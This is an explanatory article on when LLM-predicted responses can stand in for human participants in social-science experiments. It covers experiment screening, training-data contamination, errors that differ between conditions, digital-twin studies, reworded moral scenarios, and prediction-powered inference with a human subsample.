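The evidence is strongest for using predicted responses to choose which experiments to run. Supplementing a human sample with them is statistically sound but has so far only slightly reduced the number of participants needed. Replacing participants relies on an assumption that researchers can't check without collecting the human responses that the predictions would replace.

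### Choosing which experiments to run

Suppose a researcher has thirty candidate messages and can test only five. The true effects average d = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Five messages chosen at random would average 0.2, and the best five would average about 0.34. If predicted and true effects correlate at only 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, the five messages with the highest predictions would average about 0.27, which is half of the possible gain over random choice.

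Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilots and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. They draw on Hewitt and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 forecast effects somewhat better than laypeople. But they note that Hewitt and colleagues don't report GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found hard to predict, which would matter most for discovery.

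Small effects are a problem for screening. Hullman, Broska and colleagues point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that many effects in social science lie between r = 0.1 and 0.35, so even a slight bias in a model can produce false leads. They cite work by Manning and colleagues in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and failed on two of the smaller ones.

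A researcher who tests only the messages a model ranks highly will also never learn which good ones it ranked low. Testing a few low-ranked messages would help identify them. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to publish model predictions and expert forecasts before collecting human data, so that others can check how often each is right.

### Why success on past studies is not enough

Many researchers show that a model reproduces known results and then treat its answers in a new study as if people had given them. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support firm conclusions about human behaviour. They rely on a theoretical result by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), which gives two conditions under which model answers can safely replace human ones.

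The first condition is that the model has not trained on any scenario the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. If it has trained on the scenarios used to test it, its success on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. The developers of the largest commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers usually can't rule this out. Only three of the studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed tested a model on data it couldn't have seen.

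The second condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity of interest. For a treatment effect,

predicted effect = true effect + (average error in the treatment condition − average error in the control condition).

In the example from the first section, the gloomy headline raised worry by 0.6 points. Suppose a model's answers are 0.2 too high for readers of that headline and 0.2 too low for readers of the weather headline. Its average error across the two headlines is zero, but it predicts an effect of 1.0 instead of 0.6. Simulating more readers would make the researcher more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

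Even highly accurate predictions can lead to wrong estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When the researchers used its labels in a regression, the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Relying on predicted responses differs from the generalising from past cases that all science does, because experimenters can make their usual assumptions true, for instance by assigning participants at random, but can't make a model's errors equal across conditions. Checking whether the errors are equal takes human answers from the new study.

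A researcher can define a complete set of scenarios in advance, such as every combination of group size and budget in an economic game, and run a random selection of them with people. The model's accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if it has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate does not apply to scenarios outside the set.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, show what can go wrong outside such a set. They ran 19 preregistered studies on panel members who had already answered more than 500 questions. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers to create a digital twin, a simulation of that person, and then ran the same studies on the twins.

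One study tested the default effect, the tendency to stay with the option that applies automatically. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, the subject of a well-known 2003 paper, but the participants didn't, while for a green energy plan the participants showed the effect and the twins didn't. Earlier research had found that a reminder about accuracy makes people more selective about the political headlines they share, and another study tested whether the same is true of entertainment headlines. The reminder had no reliable effect on 1,003 participants but made their twins more selective, so a researcher who had asked only the twins would have reported that the published finding extends to entertainment news.

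### Thirty moral scenarios with a few words changed

Two experimental conditions often differ by only a few words, so a model's predictions have to reflect small changes in wording that alter the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. They reworded each one slightly, for example changing "to shame him" to "to shave him" in a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions.

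| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on millions of laboratory choices, did no better here than the original Llama model.

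The correlations of 0.99 are less impressive than they look, because people rated every original scenario as either clearly good or clearly bad. On the published ratings, a program that only sorted the scenarios into those two groups would also reach 0.99. Many of the reworded scenarios are morally neutral or odd. That makes them harder to rate, which probably explains part of the drop, but not why the models' ratings changed so much less than people's.

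All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well handle such sentences better. But the test shows that a researcher could validate a model on familiar scenarios, find near-perfect agreement with human responses, and still be badly wrong about the next condition.

Agreement on average ratings can hide other differences too. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people's judgements of the motives behind a disclosure with those of five models. The models broadly recovered selected patterns in the outcomes, but judged the disclosures kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less closely related to judgements of moral character than they were in people. A researcher studying that relationship would have got misleading results from those models, even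 though their average judgements looked human.

### Correcting a prediction with a human subsample

Researchers who collect some human answers can use them to correct the model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts how 1,000 people would answer the question about the American economy, and the predictions average 5.3. The researcher puts the question to 100 other people drawn at random from the same population, and their answers average 4.7. The model's predictions for those hundred people average 5.2, so it is 0.5 too high on average. The corrected estimate is

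5.3 − (5.2 − 4.7) = 4.8.

A model that overestimated everyone by a further half point would lead to the same result, because the extra error would cancel out.

The estimate can also be written as 4.7 + (5.3 − 5.2), the human mean plus a small adjustment. The model expects the hundred people to answer 0.1 lower than the thousand, which suggests that chance made the human sample slightly too low. How far to trust that suggestion depends on how well the model can tell people apart. A method called prediction-powered inference therefore gives the adjustment a weight λ:

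estimate = human mean + λ · (predicted mean for the 1,000 − predicted mean for the 100).

With λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model, and λ = 1 gives the 4.8 above. The best weight depends on the correlation ρ between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same people. With n participants and N further predictions, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction

ρ² / (1 + n/N).

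Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 1.65, the predictions have one of 1, and ρ is 0.2. The human mean alone has a standard error of 0.165. With full weight on the adjustment, the standard error rises to 0.178, so the model makes the estimate worse. The best weight is 0.3, which gives an estimate of 4.73 and a standard error of 0.162. The next table shows how many participants the researcher would need, without a model, to match 100 participants and 1,000 predictions:

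| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of participants |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 113 |
| 0.50 | 129 |
| 0.70 | 180 |

When predictions correlate with human responses at 0.2, a thousand predictions provide about as much information as four participants. Real applications have done somewhat better. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The resulting estimates were at most as precise as estimates from 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, Krsteski and colleagues used predictions to increase the effective sample size by up to 14%.

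The correction doesn't require the model to be accurate or unbiased, but both groups have to come from the same population, or the researcher has to reweight them to match. The model must not have trained on the answers used to correct it, and the human sample has to be large enough to estimate the average error reliably.

### Predicting the effect without predicting the people

For a treatment effect, the relevant correlation is the one within conditions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured it for 12 classic experiments, using twins of people from the same panel. In a framing experiment, which tests how the description of a choice affects decisions, the human effect was d = 0.761 and the twins' was 0.941. That is a good replication by the usual standards, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003, so the twins contained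 almost no information about which people would answer higher or lower than others in the same condition.

The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028. The highest, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' predicted effect was in the wrong direction. Making up for a missing tenth of the participants would require a correlation above √0.1 (about 0.32), which none of the 12 experiments reached. Wang and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about political opponents, where a person's party should help predict their answers. Newer models and richer profiles improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

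This kind of correction can't reduce the number of participants needed when a model predicts only group distributions. Chiron predicts the same distribution for everyone in a condition, so its predictions have zero correlation with individual responses within that condition, however accurate its predicted effects are. A researcher could still use Chiron's forecast as a prior estimate and combine it with the human result. But that means assuming its errors in the new study will resemble those in past ones, which is the assumption the correction was meant to avoid.

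### Why knowing more about a person helps so little

Across Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated at about 0.20 with those of their human counterparts. The correlation was 0.15 with only demographic traits in the prompt and 0.08 with no personal information. It stayed above zero in that last case because some participants saw different versions of a question. Individual accuracy hardly changed, at 74.8% with all 500 answers, 74.6% with demographic traits and 73.4% with no personal information. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the outcomes. The twins' means were off by 0.35 human standard deviations on average, roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking eight to ten people.

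Finetuned models didn't solve the problem. In an appendix, Peng and colleagues report that Centaur was more accurate than the Llama model it came from but less accurate than GPT-4.1. They suggest that Centaur was at a disadvantage because it was trained on single questions and different kinds of study, and wasn't taught to use personal profiles. They also finetuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, but the finetuned version did not significantly outperform the original.

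Binz and colleagues found even less benefit from personal details in Psych-201. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. The effect on predictions of that person's responses ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02 across models. It was no larger in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. But the transcripts already contain the person's earlier responses, which may reveal most of what the interview would add. Binz and colleagues also leave open the possibility that such details help to predict the responses of a whole population.

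The limit may be partly that people are hard to predict, whatever the model. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical method separately for each outcome, using the same 500 answers about each person. Even when trained on 650 participants, its predictions correlated with the actual answers at less than 0.29, which would reduce the variance of an estimate by at most about 8%. The twins matched the correlation that the statistical method reached with about 180 participants, without being given any answers from the new study. That is an advantage for a researcher who wants a rough idea of who will respond more strongly before recruiting anyone.

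### Training on a pilot sample

Kolluri and colleagues recommend that researchers finetune models on the datasets they already have. A pilot sample is an obvious candidate, since Kolluri and colleagues got most of the improvement in their tests by training on a tenth of the participants. Training on the pilot could also raise the correlation that the statistical correction depends on.

However, the researcher can't use the same answers to train the model and to correct its predictions. A model fits the people it was trained on better than it fits new people, so its average error on them, and therefore the correction, would be too small. With a pilot of 200 people, the researcher could train on 100 and correct with the other 100. They could then swap the halves, train a second model and average the two estimates.

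Whether combining predicted and human responses is worthwhile depends on how much participants cost. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human responses for a stable correction of the predictions would be just as satisfied using those responses alone. They see a better case for the combined approach in areas such as health interventions, where precision matters a great deal and budgets are limited.
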